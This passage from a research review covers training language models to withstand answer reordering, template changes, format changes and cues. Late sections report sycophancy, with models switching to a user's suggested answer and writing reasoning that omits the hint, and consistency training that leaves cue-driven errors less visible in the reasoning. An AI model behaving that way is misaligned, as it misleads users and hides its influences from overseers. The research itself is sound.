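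A model that has never seen such input may do worse on it. Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, therefore trained Llama-2-7b and its chat version on 12,147 MMLU questions in set format. Control models trained on the same questions in the ordinary format. The choice of loss mattered a great deal. Training with cross-entropy lowered accuracy, which they attribute to its failure to penalise wrong options that score nearly as high as the right one. Training with a margin loss raised accuracy:

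L = max(0, m − (p − n))

Here p is the average log-probability per token of the correct option, n is the same average for the highest-scoring wrong option, and m is the margin, set to 1. If p is −0.5 and n is −0.8, the gap p − n is 0.3 and the loss is 0.7. The loss reaches zero once the gap is 1, when a typical token in the correct option is about 2.7 times as probable as one in the wrong option.

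Only ARC-Challenge and CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, tested the models on new questions, since the MMLU scores come from the training questions. Brown and McIlroy's charts show that the untrained models' accuracy varied considerably across 24 option orders with ordinary prompts. In set format, order has no effect even without training, so training could improve only accuracy. After margin training, both models answered a larger share of questions correctly in set format than they had originally got right in at least one of two orders.

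The control models scored lower, but they were tested in set format without having been trained on it. The comparison therefore shows that training on the format helps. The charts would also need to include the control models' scores on ordinary prompts to show that invariance helps.

Outside multiple choice, the results were worse. Llama-2-7b's perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, rose only from 12.66 to 12.76. But when Brown and McIlroy split 20-sentence passages from company reports into four unordered groups of sentences, the chat model summarised them much worse than in the normal order, and the fine-tuning didn't help. The order of sentences in a report carries meaning, so a model that cannot detect it has lost information. *RoToR* (2025) addresses this problem by routing inputs differently depending on whether their order matters.

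### Set-LLM

Egressy and Stühmer make similar changes to the model but let the question and the options attend to each other. If the question occupies positions 0 to 5, every option starts at position 6. Options can't attend directly to one another, but the question and the answer can attend to all of them, so the model can still compare them.

Blocking attention between options is necessary because their shared position numbers create ambiguity. For example, an unordered list might contain "Paris is great" and "London is awful". Swapping "great" and "awful" leaves each word with the same position number, so a model with unrestricted attention can't match the adjectives to the cities. With the block, "great" can draw on "Paris" but not on "London".

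The proof of invariance starts from the fact that reordering the options rearranges the rows of numbers that represent their tokens but doesn't change the numbers. Each layer combines rows through weighted sums, which don't depend on the order of their terms, so the answer stays the same. On real hardware, rounding errors do depend on the order of addition, and Egressy and Stühmer had to test at 32-bit precision to remove them.

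They adapted five Gemma and Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained each one first on about 10,000 general instructions and then on one of four datasets: ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, PIQA (physical common sense) or SIQA (social situations). The table shows Gemma 2B's accuracy averaged over the four datasets. The worst-order column counts a question as correct only if the model answers it correctly in every order tested.

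| Gemma 2B after fine-tuning | Average order | Worst order |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 73.1 | 59.2 |
| Ordinary model, majority vote over orders | 74.2 | 74.2 |
| Two-way attention, ordinary positions | 75.2 | 62.8 |
| Shared positions, no block | 72.5 | 72.5 |
| Set-LLM | 76.8 | 76.8 |

### Does zero order sensitivity bring other gains?

Set-LLM works as a natural experiment because its order sensitivity is exactly zero. If order sensitivity were a symptom of poor understanding, we might expect removing it to improve other things.

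Accuracy did improve, but the table suggests that invariance was only part of the reason. The version with two-way attention, which lets earlier parts of the prompt draw on later parts, is still sensitive to order but achieves more than half of Set-LLM's gain. Invariant models can also differ widely in ability. Three rows in the table show no order sensitivity, and their accuracy ranges from 72.5% to 76.8%. A fourth invariant model, which ignored the order of every word in the prompt, averaged 51.7% without the general instruction training.

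The gain also varied between models. Averaged over the four datasets, it was 3.7 points for Gemma 2B, 2.6 for Llama 3.2 1B, 2.0 for Llama 3.2 3B and 1.0 for Llama 3.1 8B, while Gemma 7B lost 0.1. The larger models had less room to improve.

Egressy and Stühmer trained Gemma 2B on each of four datasets and tested it on the other three. Set-LLM beat the ordinary fine-tuned model in 11 of 12 cases, by an average of 3.0 points. A majority vote over the ordinary model's answers gained 1.3 points without changing the network. The remaining 1.7 points could come from invariance during training or from two-way attention, but Egressy and Stühmer did not test these two effects separately on new datasets.

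The preprint reports no test of whether Set-LLM is also steadier under paraphrase. The proof gives no reason to expect that it would be, since a paraphrase replaces the tokens. Label bias can't arise in these experiments because the prompts list the options without letters or numbers. If a user added letters and then reassigned them, the tokens would change and the guarantee would no longer apply.

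### New datasets are not new perturbations

If a model trained on MMLU questions with reordered answer options also stays stable when ARC options are reordered, it has learned something that isn't tied to particular questions. But the test uses the same kind of perturbation as training, so the result is consistent with either a narrow or a general repair. Brown and McIlroy, Guda and colleagues, and the *Set-LLM* preprint all tested new datasets but not new kinds of perturbation.

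Zheng and colleagues also tested the trained Llama with order-only and label-only changes, whereas in training the two had always changed together. The judging tasks give the clearest comparison because every test has exactly two versions. On PreferenceBench, a set of paired replies, the model made the same choice 87.2% of the time when order and labels changed together, 66.9% when only the order changed and 62.8% when only the labels did. On JudgeBench, a harder set, the figures were 58.3%, 45.5% and 79.0%. The training seems to have fixed mainly the combined change on PreferenceBench, while the JudgeBench result is mixed. But the paper doesn't report how the untrained model handled the separate changes, so the training may have raised all of those scores or lowered some.

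They also rewrote the prompt and found that two measures of letter preference stayed low. This is weak evidence of general repair because the new prompt tells the model to ignore the order and labels of the answers, and the paper again omits the untrained model. The measures also show only whether the model still favored a letter, not whether the new wording changed its answers.

### Repairing the test instead

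A tester who wants a trustworthy score can change the test instead of the model. *ABCD* replaces the letters with identical dashes and asks the model to write out its chosen option in full. A small program then picks the listed option closest in meaning to the model's answer. This needs only one run per order and about 3% more computing time than the standard method.

The protocol grew out of an experiment with meaningless questions. *ABCD* introduces NonsenseQA, whose 1,000 questions and options consist of random words, with the "correct" option chosen at random. With the options in their original order, the models scored about 25%, as expected from guessing. The researchers then moved the correct option to the same position in the test questions and in the five worked examples before each one. When letters labeled the options, every model averaged at least 40%, and some scored above 95%.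 They were copying the pattern in the examples, which is different from having a fixed preference for a letter or position. When dashes replaced the letters and the models had to write out their answers, eight of the 13 fell back to an average of 25%. Requiring written-out answers lowered scores more than removing the letters did.

On five real benchmarks, the protocol cut the variance in accuracy across positions to about a third on average. On MMLU-Pro, however, variance fell for only seven of the 13 models, and for gpt-oss-20b it almost quadrupled. Most of these tests also moved the correct answers in the worked examples, so part of the improvement comes from blocking the copied pattern. The exception is GPQA, where the examples stayed fixed and variance still fell by about half.

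A repaired test gives a fairer score, but the model's biases are unchanged when it encounters lettered lists elsewhere. *ABCD* also considers the risk that developers will train on the diagnostic itself. It provides a program that generates NonsenseQA questions instead of a fixed set, because training on a fixed set could hide a model's biases without removing them.

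## Experiments on wording and answer format: do the gains reach new templates and tasks?

Four answer options can appear in only 24 orders, but a question can be worded in more ways than any training set can include. Training on varied wording is therefore useful only if the model also performs well on wording it has never seen. Researchers test this by leaving some templates, or entire tasks, out of training and then testing the model on them.

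### Training on many templates

Sadrieh and Štefánik trained models on 48 datasets, covering tasks such as question answering, sentiment and summarisation. They tested them on 11 datasets from other kinds of task, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another or working out what a pronoun refers to. Each test dataset has 5 to 15 templates for presenting its questions. In one question, the speaker's view of a cinema screen was blocked, and the model must choose whether the cause was a whispering couple behind or a tall person in front. One template asks for the most plausible cause, another asks the model to continue the sentence, and a third puts the two options before the question.

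The experiments used four base models, which have learned to continue text but not to follow instructions: Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen3-8B, Llama3.2-1B and Llama3.1-8B. The two larger models were trained with LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of the original parameters. The score is Rouge-L, which measures how closely the wording of the model's answer matches the reference answer, from 0 for no shared words to 1 for a perfect match.

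The simplest methods differ only in how they fill a batch, the group of examples behind a single update of the model's parameters.

| Schedule | What a batch contains |
|---|---|
| Single | Many questions, all in their dataset's first template |
| All shuffled | A random mix of questions and templates |
| All in one batch | Fewer questions, each in every template |
| One at a time | Many questions in one template; the same questions return later in the others |

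Two further methods add a penalty to the ordinary loss. PPCL (prompt perturbation consistency learning) is Qiang and colleagues' consistency loss. Where that loss compares output probabilities, CoIN (contrastive instruction tuning), a method by Yan and colleagues, compares hidden states, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each token. It takes four prompts at a time: a question, the same question in a second template, a different question in the first template, and that different question in a third template. The penalty is

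L = −log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / (exp(s⁺/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ)) ]

where s⁺ is the similarity between the two versions of the original question, the sum runs over its similarities s⁻ to the two versions of the other question, and τ is 0.05. If s⁺ is 0.8 and the other two similarities are 0.7 and 0.5, the penalty is 0.13. If s⁺ drops to 0.6, so that the question now resembles a different question in the same template more than it resembles its own rewording, the penalty rises to 2.14.

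### The worst template improves, but a large gap remains

The table gives each model's score on its worst template, averaged over the 11 test datasets. The last column, calculated from the published scores, is the gap between the best and worst templates as a share of the average score, after averaging over the four models.

| Training | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.2-1B | Llama3.1-8B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
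| Single | 0.308 | 0.416 | 0.210 | 0.519 | 56% |
| Single, five passes | 0.354 | – | 0.242 | – | – |
| All shuffled | 0.406 | 0.485 | 0.310 | 0.458 | 45% |
| All in one batch | 0.452 | 0.467 | 0.379 | 0.464 | 40% |
| One at a time | 0.449 | 0.462 | 0.363 | 0.493 | 42% |
| PPCL | 0.368 | 0.480 | 0.316 | 0.470 | 47% |
| CoIN | 0.392 | 0.480 | 0.302 | 0.530 | 43% |

On Llama3.2-1B, the one-at-a-time schedule raised the worst-template score from 0.210 to 0.363. Multi-template training also involves more updates, so Sadrieh and Štefánik gave the single-template versions of the two small models five passes through the data. The extra passes account for about a fifth of the gain on Llama3.2-1B and a third on Qwen3-0.6B. The rest seems to come from the variety of templates. The test used new templates and new tasks, so the models had learned something general about handling wording.

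Sadrieh and Štefánik report that a gap of 40–57% remains across all methods. The upper end of that range comes from the single-template baseline, while the methods that train on several templates leave a gap of 40–47%. Averaged over the models, these methods reduced the absolute gap by 14–25%.

On Llama3.1-8B, five of the six multi-template methods lowered the score on the worst-performing template, several of them by a statistically significant amount. Sadrieh and Štefánik note that this model already scored well after single-template training, and that most of its improvement came in the first 1,000 updates. The single-template baseline may also have used an unusually good template. Sadrieh's master's thesis, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, repeated the single-template training with each dataset's second and third templates and found that the choice could shift Qwen3-8B's average score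 by 8.4 points. In the thesis, training on shuffled templates raised Llama3.1-8B's average 2.0 points above the mean of the three single-template runs. The later paper compared it with the first template alone and found a gain of 0.3 points.

Qwen3-8B also did about as well with worked examples as with training. When the prompt included four solved questions from the same test dataset, the untrained model scored 0.469 on its worst template, within the 0.462–0.485 range of the multi-template methods. Those solved questions gave it an advantage, because the trained models never saw correct answers from the test tasks.

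### Better answers, or answers in the expected form?

A model can lose points under Rouge-L for choosing the wrong answer or for phrasing the right one differently from the reference, such as writing "Yes" when the reference is "True". Sadrieh and Štefánik also scored the models by rank classification, which selects the permitted answer with the highest probability under the model, so the score doesn't depend on how the model would phrase its reply.

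Most of the improvement in the worst template disappears under rank classification. With the one-at-a-time schedule, Llama3.2-1B gained 15.3 points on its worst template under Rouge-L but only 1.5 under rank classification, from 40.3% to 41.8%. Qwen3-0.6B gained 14.1 points under Rouge-L and lost 0.1 under rank classification. Guessing would average about 42% on these datasets, and the small models averaged only 47–50%, so they were not good at the tasks to begin with.

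Sadrieh and Štefánik prefer Rouge-L because users read what a model writes, and because rank classification can hide sensitivity by counting a correct option as stable even when it stays barely ahead of the others. Both are good reasons if the aim is a dependable product. But the comparison suggests that much of what the small models learned was how to reply in the form a new template called for, and that they became little better at choosing the right answer. This is a gain in robustness, but only weak evidence of better understanding.

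On the larger Llama, by contrast, PPCL raised the average score under rank classification from 54.5% to 58.7% and the worst-template score from 45.8% to 48.7%, more than any other method. The choice of measure can therefore change both which method looks best and how much training seems to help.

### Why the extra penalties add little

PPCL and CoIN rarely beat the simpler schedules. The main exceptions under Rouge-L are CoIN's worst-template score on Llama3.1-8B and its average score on Qwen3-8B. Both methods used slightly fewer templates because they need templates that share an expected answer, but shuffled training with a similar restriction scored about as well as ordinary shuffled training. Sadrieh and Štefánik did not tune CoIN's own settings, so tuning them might narrow the difference.

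Their diagnostics show what each penalty did change. For PPCL, they measured the divergence between the model's output probabilities under different templates. The table gives this divergence for the first token of Llama3.2-1B's answers, and lower numbers mean more agreement.

| Llama3.2-1B | New questions from trained tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Single | 0.109 | 0.070 |
| All shuffled | 0.032 | 0.084 |
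| PPCL | 0.024 | 0.088 |

On the trained tasks, PPCL produced the most consistent model, but shuffling the templates alone achieved most of the reduction in divergence. On new tasks, the PPCL model's outputs diverged more than those of the model trained on single templates. On the Qwen models, PPCL did not produce the lowest divergence even on the trained tasks.

CoIN's penalty applies to the hidden state at the last token of the correct answer. At that token, CoIN separated questions by meaning far better than any other method, on both trained and new tasks. But a model in use isn't given the correct answer. It starts generating from the last token of the prompt, where CoIN had little or no advantage.

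The obvious remedy is to apply the penalty at the end of the prompt, which *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* tried on the two small models. Separation there rose from 0.21 to 0.61 on Llama3.2-1B and from 0.08 to 0.61 on Qwen3-0.6B. Although greater separation at that point had gone along with higher scores across methods, average scores fell by 0.4 and 4.4 points respectively, and answers became no steadier. A developer who optimises an internal sign of robustness may therefore improve that sign without making the model more robust.

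Qiang and colleagues had already found evidence that the varied examples matter more than the penalty. They trained a Llama model to interpret voice-assistant requests, then tested it on requests altered with sound-alike words, synonyms and paraphrases, which lowered its performance. The consistency penalty alone recovered 5–19% of the loss, training on altered requests without the penalty recovered 31–60%, and the two together recovered 47–85%. The penalty did help in combination, but the test used the same three kinds of alteration as the training. PPCL also worked for Sadrieh and Štefánik in that setting.

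### Do templates pull the model in different directions?

Training adjusts each parameter using a gradient, which gives the direction and size of the change that would reduce the loss. Each template produces its own gradient for the same question. Sadrieh and Štefánik compared these gradients in the two Llama models and found that at least two templates would move a parameter in opposite directions for 57% of the trainable parameters in the smaller model and 64% in the larger. They argue that putting every template in one batch makes training reconcile these competing updates.

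The percentage makes the disagreement sound larger than it is, because a parameter counts as conflicted even if only one template differs from the rest. If the directions for five templates were random, 94% of parameters would show a conflict. The gradients also have an average cosine similarity of 0.54, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, so they partly agree. Averaging the gradients produces one that is 18–20% smaller than their typical size. Conflict is greatest in the earliest layers and falls with depth, which fits the idea that early layers respond more to surface wording.

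It is also unclear whether gradient conflict harms robustness. Putting every template in one batch gave both small models their highest worst-template scores, although it lowered their best-template scores. These batches also hold fewer different questions, so a lack of variety could explain the method's weaknesses just as well as gradient conflict does.

The thesis tests the explanation by removing the conflict. Its method, Prompt-TIES, drops the smallest fifth of each template's changes. Then, for each parameter, it averages only the changes in the direction with the larger total. For example, if three templates would change a parameter by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.5, the ordinary average is +0.07, but Prompt-TIES averages the two positive values and uses +0.35.

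*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* measures the effect by how much the score on each question varies between templates, since answers can flip even when every template has the same average score. It compares the average gap within questions with the gap between templates' averages, and estimates that comparing only the best and worst templates misses 54% of the variation within questions.

Prompt-TIES and a similar method roughly halved the variation within questions on the two small models, but lost this advantage on the LoRA-trained models. Neither method had the highest worst-template score on any model, so removing the conflict made individual answers steadier without making the hardest templates much easier. In a check of six questions on which the ordinary model had been especially erratic, Prompt-TIES gave the same answer under every template for four, but one of those four answers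 was wrong.

### Training on the model's own majority vote

*Flip-Flop Consistency*, whose method is called F2C, reports more encouraging results on the same 11 datasets that Sadrieh and Štefánik used for testing. F2C trains the model on the answer it gives under more than half of the available templates, and skips the question if there is no such answer. A second loss term moves the non-majority and less confident outputs towards the average of the most confident majority outputs.

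The paper measures agreement as the chance that two randomly chosen templates produce the same answer. If four of five templates yield "appendicitis", that chance is 0.6, while Kamal and colleagues' measure would give 0.8. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, F2C raised agreement by an average of 11.6 points and F1, an accuracy measure that balances false alarms against misses, by 8.9. Training on the majority answer without the second term, which explicitly aligns the outputs, raised agreement by 11.7 points and F1 by 8.4, so that term added little, as in PPCL.

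The results varied with how reliable the vote was. The table shows five datasets, and its second column gives the F1 of the untrained model's majority answers.

| Dataset | F1 of majority answers | F1 before → after | Agreement before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| StoryCloze (story endings) | 89.2 | 85.4 → 96.3 | 85.2 → 97.3 |
| ANLI R1 (does one text follow from another?) | 66.9 | 39.2 → 58.4 | 52.3 → 78.9 |
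| HellaSwag (what happens next?) | 37.8 | 35.4 → 70.3 | 50.9 → 77.0 |
| WSC (pronouns) | 38.7 | 42.4 → 41.7 | 74.3 → 75.2 |
| WiC (word senses) | 1.2 | 11.5 → 10.0 | 85.0 → 87.0 |

On WSC and WiC, where the vote was among the least reliable, training made the model slightly more consistent but slightly lowered its F1. On a task with two possible answers, a model that almost always gives the same one can have an F1 near zero and still be right about half the time, so the F1 of 1.2 for WiC doesn't mean that nearly every vote was wrong. HellaSwag is harder to explain, because its F1 doubled even though the starting vote was poor. The training uses no labels, but the method still depends on correct answers because the researchers used them to choose which saved version of each model to keep.

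Two further experiments, both on the Qwen model, test whether the gains carry over to new templates and tasks. In the first, the researchers trained on 5 or 10 templates from each of three datasets and on 5 from a fourth, then tested on five other templates from the same dataset. F1 and agreement on the held-out templates generally rose with more training templates, although results on one dataset dipped slightly between 5 and 10. This is good evidence that F2C teaches more than particular templates, but only within a task the model has practised.

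The second experiment trained on one dataset and tested on another. Agreement rose for 64 of the 80 dataset pairs, and F1 rose for 74. The average gain in agreement across all 80 pairs was 7.5 points. Some pairs contain similar datasets, such as successive rounds of ANLI, but by the paper's grouping of tasks, only 23 pairs contain two datasets of the same type. Even if agreement rose for all 23, it must also have risen for at least 41 of the 57 pairs with different task types.

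### Can both results be right?

The two studies differ in ways that make F2C's results look better. F2C starts from models that already follow instructions, and its main experiment trains them on questions and templates from the same dataset used to test them. Sadrieh and Štefánik start from base models and test only on new types of task.

F2C's scoring is also more lenient because it compares the probabilities of the permitted answers, much as rank classification does, so a model can't lose points for phrasing an answer badly. With this kind of scoring, the averages of all of Sadrieh and Štefánik's methods on Qwen3-8B were within 0.3 points of one another.

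The studies also use different baselines. F2C's main baseline is the untrained model, so its gains include anything the model learned about the task or the expected answers. Sadrieh and Štefánik compare their methods with a model already trained on one template. If they had used the untrained Llama3.2-1B as the baseline, the average score would have risen from 0.051 to more than 0.5, and every method would have appeared to produce a large gain.

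The two sets of results are fairly similar. On average across the published figures for Qwen, F2C reduced the standard deviation of F1 across templates from 10.0 to 6.7 points, so two-thirds of the variation remained even after training on the test datasets' own templates. Sadrieh and Štefánik's methods left at least three-quarters of the best-to-worst gap on new tasks. These measures differ, but in both studies training reduced some of the variation, including on new wording.

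Neither study tests a different kind of perturbation, such as typos. The new templates reword and rearrange the question just as the training templates do. The thesis suggests that even here much of the benefit comes from coverage. Multi-template training beat single-template training by more on templates included in its training than on new ones, and each added template helped less than the one before. But the two sets of templates came from different tasks, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

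### The same question in four answer formats

Changing the answer format is a larger edit than changing the wording, because the model must respond in a different way. In *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) turned multiple-choice questions into true/false, fill-in-the-blank and open questions, with three paraphrases of each format. They started with 80,694 questions from six benchmarks, including MMLU, and kept 11,842 that made sense in every format and had a clear answer. Human checkers reviewed a sample of the rewrites and judged that about 92% preserved the original answer, so some apparent failures may come from faulty questions.

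A model solves a format if it answers at least two of the three paraphrases correctly. Liu and colleagues define robustness as

robustness = (share of questions solved in all four formats) / (share solved in at least one)

For GLM4-9B, this ratio was 0.158 (0.1208/0.7669) before training and 0.213 (0.1961/0.9222) after training on every question in every format, an improvement of 35%.

Training in four formats also uses four times as many examples as training on multiple choice alone. To separate the effect of variety from that of quantity, they trained two models with only 30% of the questions expanded into all four formats, a method they call FormatMix. They chose the 30% at random for one model and, for the other, chose the questions on which the untrained model's accuracy varied most between formats. They also trained a control model on the same number of examples, all multiple-choice.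 All figures in the table are percentages.

| GLM4-9B | Any format | All four | Robustness | Multiple choice | True/false | Fill-in | Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 76.7 | 12.1 | 15.8 | 47.7 | 62.6 | 24.8 | 26.6 |
| Multiple choice only | 81.6 | 12.1 | 14.8 | 53.2 | 63.5 | 22.6 | 26.6 |
| 30% random | 90.4 | 17.0 | 18.8 | 51.6 | 73.9 | 28.0 | 30.7 |
| 30% selected | 90.2 | 17.8 | 19.7 | 51.1 | 73.9 | 28.4 | 30.7 |
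| All formats | 92.2 | 19.6 | 21.3 | 52.7 | 77.5 | 32.5 | 34.2 |

In the control, extra multiple-choice practice raised the multiple-choice score by 5.5 points but did not improve the score on open questions. The same amount of practice in mixed formats raised scores in all four formats, so variety explains the gain in robustness better than quantity does. Selecting the inconsistent questions helped slightly here, but not reliably on Llama-3.1-8B.

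### How much could guessing contribute?

Guessing can inflate the "any format" figure because one of the formats is true/false. About half of the statements are false, so a model that guesses has a 50% chance of getting at least two of three right and "solving" the question. If it also guessed at four-option multiple choice, it would "solve" about 58% of the questions in at least one format.

Guessing could easily account for much of the untrained model's 76.7%. If the model solved 53% of the questions in another format and guessed at random on the true/false versions of the rest, it would score about 76.5%.

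Random guessing can't fully explain the 92.2% true/false score after training. The scores for multiple choice, fill-in and open questions add up to 119.4%, but that sum counts each question solved in all four formats three times. Without those duplicates, at most 80.2% of questions were solved in at least one of the three formats. If the model judged the true/false statements for all of those questions correctly and guessed on the rest, it would average at most 90.1%. It must therefore have done better than chance on true/false statements about questions it couldn't answer in any other format.

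This could be real knowledge, since recognising a fact is often easier than recalling it. Or the trained model may have learned to spot traces of how the statements were made, because the program built false statements from the wrong options and the same group of language models wrote the training and test statements. The "any format" figure had already reached 90.7% with only 10% of the questions expanded, which fits either explanation.

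Guessing inflates the "any format" figure, which lowers the robustness ratio, so guessing did not create the reported improvement. A fairer denominator is the number of questions each model solved as fill-in-the-blank, which guessing hardly affects. Of those questions, the untrained model solved 49% in all four formats, the multiple-choice control 53%, and the three mixed-format models 60–62%. Mixed-format training still has an advantage of seven to nine points over the control, but better true/false scores may account for a good part of it.

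### New questions, but no new formats

Liu and colleagues tested on questions that the models had not seen, but every format in the main test was also in the mixed training. The model may therefore have learned the four formats separately. To show that format practice generalises, they would have to test on a format left out of training, such as open questions after training on the other three. The multiple-choice control comes closest to this test, and its skill did not transfer to open questions.

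Liu and colleagues also tested on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks by other researchers. Training in all formats raised the multiple-choice score by 0.9 points, open answers by 1.2 and true/false by 0.1, compared with 5.0, 7.6 and 14.9 points on their own test questions. The multiple-choice control did better than the mixed-format model on multiple choice and true/false, but worse on open answers. Smaller gains were likely because these tasks depend more on reasoning than on facts, but the true/false gain almost disappeared, which suggests that much of it was specific to the statements in Liu and colleagues' collection.

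Larger models did better without any of this training than smaller models did with it. The untrained GLM4-32B had a robustness of 0.289, compared with 0.213 for the fully trained 9B model, and solved 26.0% of questions in all four formats, compared with 19.6%. Llama shows the same pattern, with a robustness of 0.207 for the untrained 70B model and 0.149 for the trained 8B one. Greater knowledge may explain this, because a model that can recall an answer without seeing options is likely to get the other formats right too. The larger models' developers may also have given them more practice with varied formats. Multi-format training still raised the 32B model's robustness to 0.333, but the model failed in at least one format on two-thirds of the questions it solved in another.

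## Experiments that test a different kind of perturbation from the one trained

Testing a model on new option orders, templates or datasets can't show whether training reduced its fragility in general or only to the kind of perturbation it was trained on, because these tests don't change the kind of perturbation. The fullest early attempt to train on one kind and test on others taught a model to ignore hints about the answer.

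### Ignoring a user's suggestion

Language models tend to agree with their users, which researchers call sycophancy. If a user adds "I think the answer is B" to the appendicitis question, a model may switch to cholecystitis and write reasoning that supports the new diagnosis without mentioning the hint. This hint is a cue, meaning text that favors an option without giving good evidence for it. Adding a cue is an answer-preserving edit because the scan stays the same.

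Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to ignore suggested answers. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) first collects the model's response to the plain question, then adds a cue that names a randomly chosen option and trains the model to give the same response. The method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so a model that wrongly diagnosed pancreatitis without a cue learns to repeat that mistake when a cue is present.

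The training set had 10,000 cued questions, half of them with step-by-step reasoning, and 10,000 general instructions to preserve the model's other abilities. The cue appeared in 64 wordings and a negated form, at various places in the prompt. A self-training control model was trained on the same amount of text without cues in the questions, which isolates the effect of extra practice on the model's own answers.

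For most cues, Chua and colleagues measured how much more often the model chose a particular wrong option when the cue favored it:

B = P(cued wrong option | cue) − P(same option | no cue)

The untrained model chose the wrong option 35.5% of the time with a suggested answer and 12.5% without one, so B was 23 percentage points. After BCT, the model chose the wrong option 15.6% of the time with the suggestion, and B was 3 points. Two rows of the table use simpler measures. One is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user asks "Are you sure?", and the other is how often it changes its preference between two chatbot replies when they swap places.

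| Change to the prompt | Untrained | Control | BCT | BCT ÷ untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggested answer (trained) | 23 | 16 | 3 | 0.14 |
| Wrong Few-Shot: the same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 28 | 10 | 0.29 |
| "Are you sure?" | 50 | 39 | 17 | 0.34 |
| Squares: a black square marks the right option in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 34 | 21 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about a wrong option | 14 | 12 | 6 | 0.42 |
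| Hindsight: the examples suggest judging bets by their outcome | 34 | 33 | 25 | 0.73 |
| Post Hoc: the conversation contains a planted wrong answer from the model | 33 | 32 | 25 | 0.74 |
| Argument for a wrong option | 67 | 72 | 59 | 0.89 |
| Positional Bias: two replies swap places | 51 | 48 | 49 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight held-out changes | 43 | 38 | 27 | 0.63 |

BCT reduced the effect of the trained cue by 86% and the average effect of the held-out changes by 37%. The test questions also came from datasets that were not in the training set. These results are the strongest early evidence of general repair, but the control, which was trained without any cues, also achieved a 12% reduction. Relative to the control, BCT reduced the average effect of the held-out changes by about 29%.

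The individual results also vary widely around the average. Training on suggested answers removed 71% of the effect of a wrongly answered example, but only 11% of the effect of an argument and 5% of the effect of position. The control did slightly better than BCT on position, so there is no evidence that learning to ignore cues helped there.

Much of the transfer depended on varied wording. When Chua and colleagues trained with a single version of the suggestion, the average effect of the held-out changes fell by 20%, compared with 37% with varied versions. That was not much more than the control's 12%. Varied templates similarly helped models handle new templates, but here the variety also helped with different kinds of cue.

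BCT made the model's answers depend less on some things that should not matter, which is part of understanding as defined in this report, but it did not improve the model's knowledge of the subjects. Without any cue, the model's accuracy was 61.5%, compared with 61.1% for the control and 62.9% before training.

### The same training on newer models

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, applied BCT to Google's Gemma and Gemini models. They also introduced activation consistency training (ACT), which compares the numbers inside the model instead of the words it writes. Its loss is the average, over layers and tokens, of

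‖h(cued) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h(cued) is the model's hidden state on the cued prompt and h₀(plain) is the original model's hidden state on the plain one. The loss covers only the stretch of text after the cue, which is the same in both prompts. The table shows how often each model avoided the wrong option that a user had suggested, in percent.

| Model | Untrained | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 | 61.7 | 64.0 |
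| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 | 80.0 | 82.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 | 74.0 | 73.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 | 79.5 | 80.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 | 89.2 | 86.7 |

Both methods helped every model, though ACT barely changed Gemini, which already resisted most suggestions. But the test used new questions with only the kind of cue used in training, and it had no self-training control.

In *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching*, Imran, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B to ignore arguments for a wrong option, then tested them on five other cues, using questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very difficult benchmark. BCT reduced the average effect of the held-out cues on Llama but not on GPT-OSS, mainly because GPT-OSS followed planted earlier answers more often than before. This increase, an example of relocation, appeared on the only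 held-out cue that involved more than one turn of conversation.

BCT also made the remaining errors harder to detect by reading the model's reasoning. When a cue still changed the answer, the trained models mentioned the cue in their reasoning much less often than before training. The control models mentioned it about as often as before, so Imran and colleagues attribute the change to the consistency objective. BCT trains the model to reproduce a response written without the cue, and such a response never mentions one.

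Their alternative, rate-matching consistency training (RMCT), leaves the model free to mention the cue. It uses reinforcement learning, and each sampled answer to a cued question earns the reward

r = −(p − p₀)(T − p)

where p is the share of sampled answers that choose the cued option, p₀ is the share that choose the same option without the cue, and T is 1 if this particular answer chooses it and 0 otherwise. If the cue raises the share from 5% to 40%, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.21 and any other answer earns +0.14. RMCT reduced the average effect of held-out cues on both models. It mostly preserved mentions of the cue, except that GPT-OSS mentioned the trained cue less.

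Some of the changed answers were probably due to chance, because Imran and colleagues sampled one answer with the cue and one without, and the models got at most about a quarter of the uncued questions right.

Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) make the most direct comparison in *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*. They trained Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same suggested-answer data with BCT, ACT, RMCT and a method that matches attention patterns. All four methods reduced the effect of the trained cue on both models, in some cases almost to nothing, but had less effect on five held-out cue types. BCT barely changed how often Llama followed the held-out cues. RMCT transferred best, but on Gemma much of its advantage came from a new preference for option D, which the model chose for 54% of uncued questions. This preference makes the model appear to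 resist cues that name A, B or C.

The two studies' results therefore conflict on whether BCT transfers on Llama 3.1 8B. Imran and colleagues trained on arguments and had the model reason before answering. Gupta, Zhang and Jin trained on suggested answers, always placed before the question, and asked for the answer letter immediately. Any of these differences could affect transfer, and GPT-3.5's results already showed that the variety of the training cues does.

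### Did the models learn to disregard inserted text?

Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT failed on Positional Bias because there is no inserted sentence for the model to ignore. The options always appear in some order, so there is no plain version of the question whose answers the model could imitate.

A test with paraphrased questions fits this explanation. Chua and colleagues had GPT-4 write ten variants of each question and measured how much the answers varied, using entropy:

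H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ

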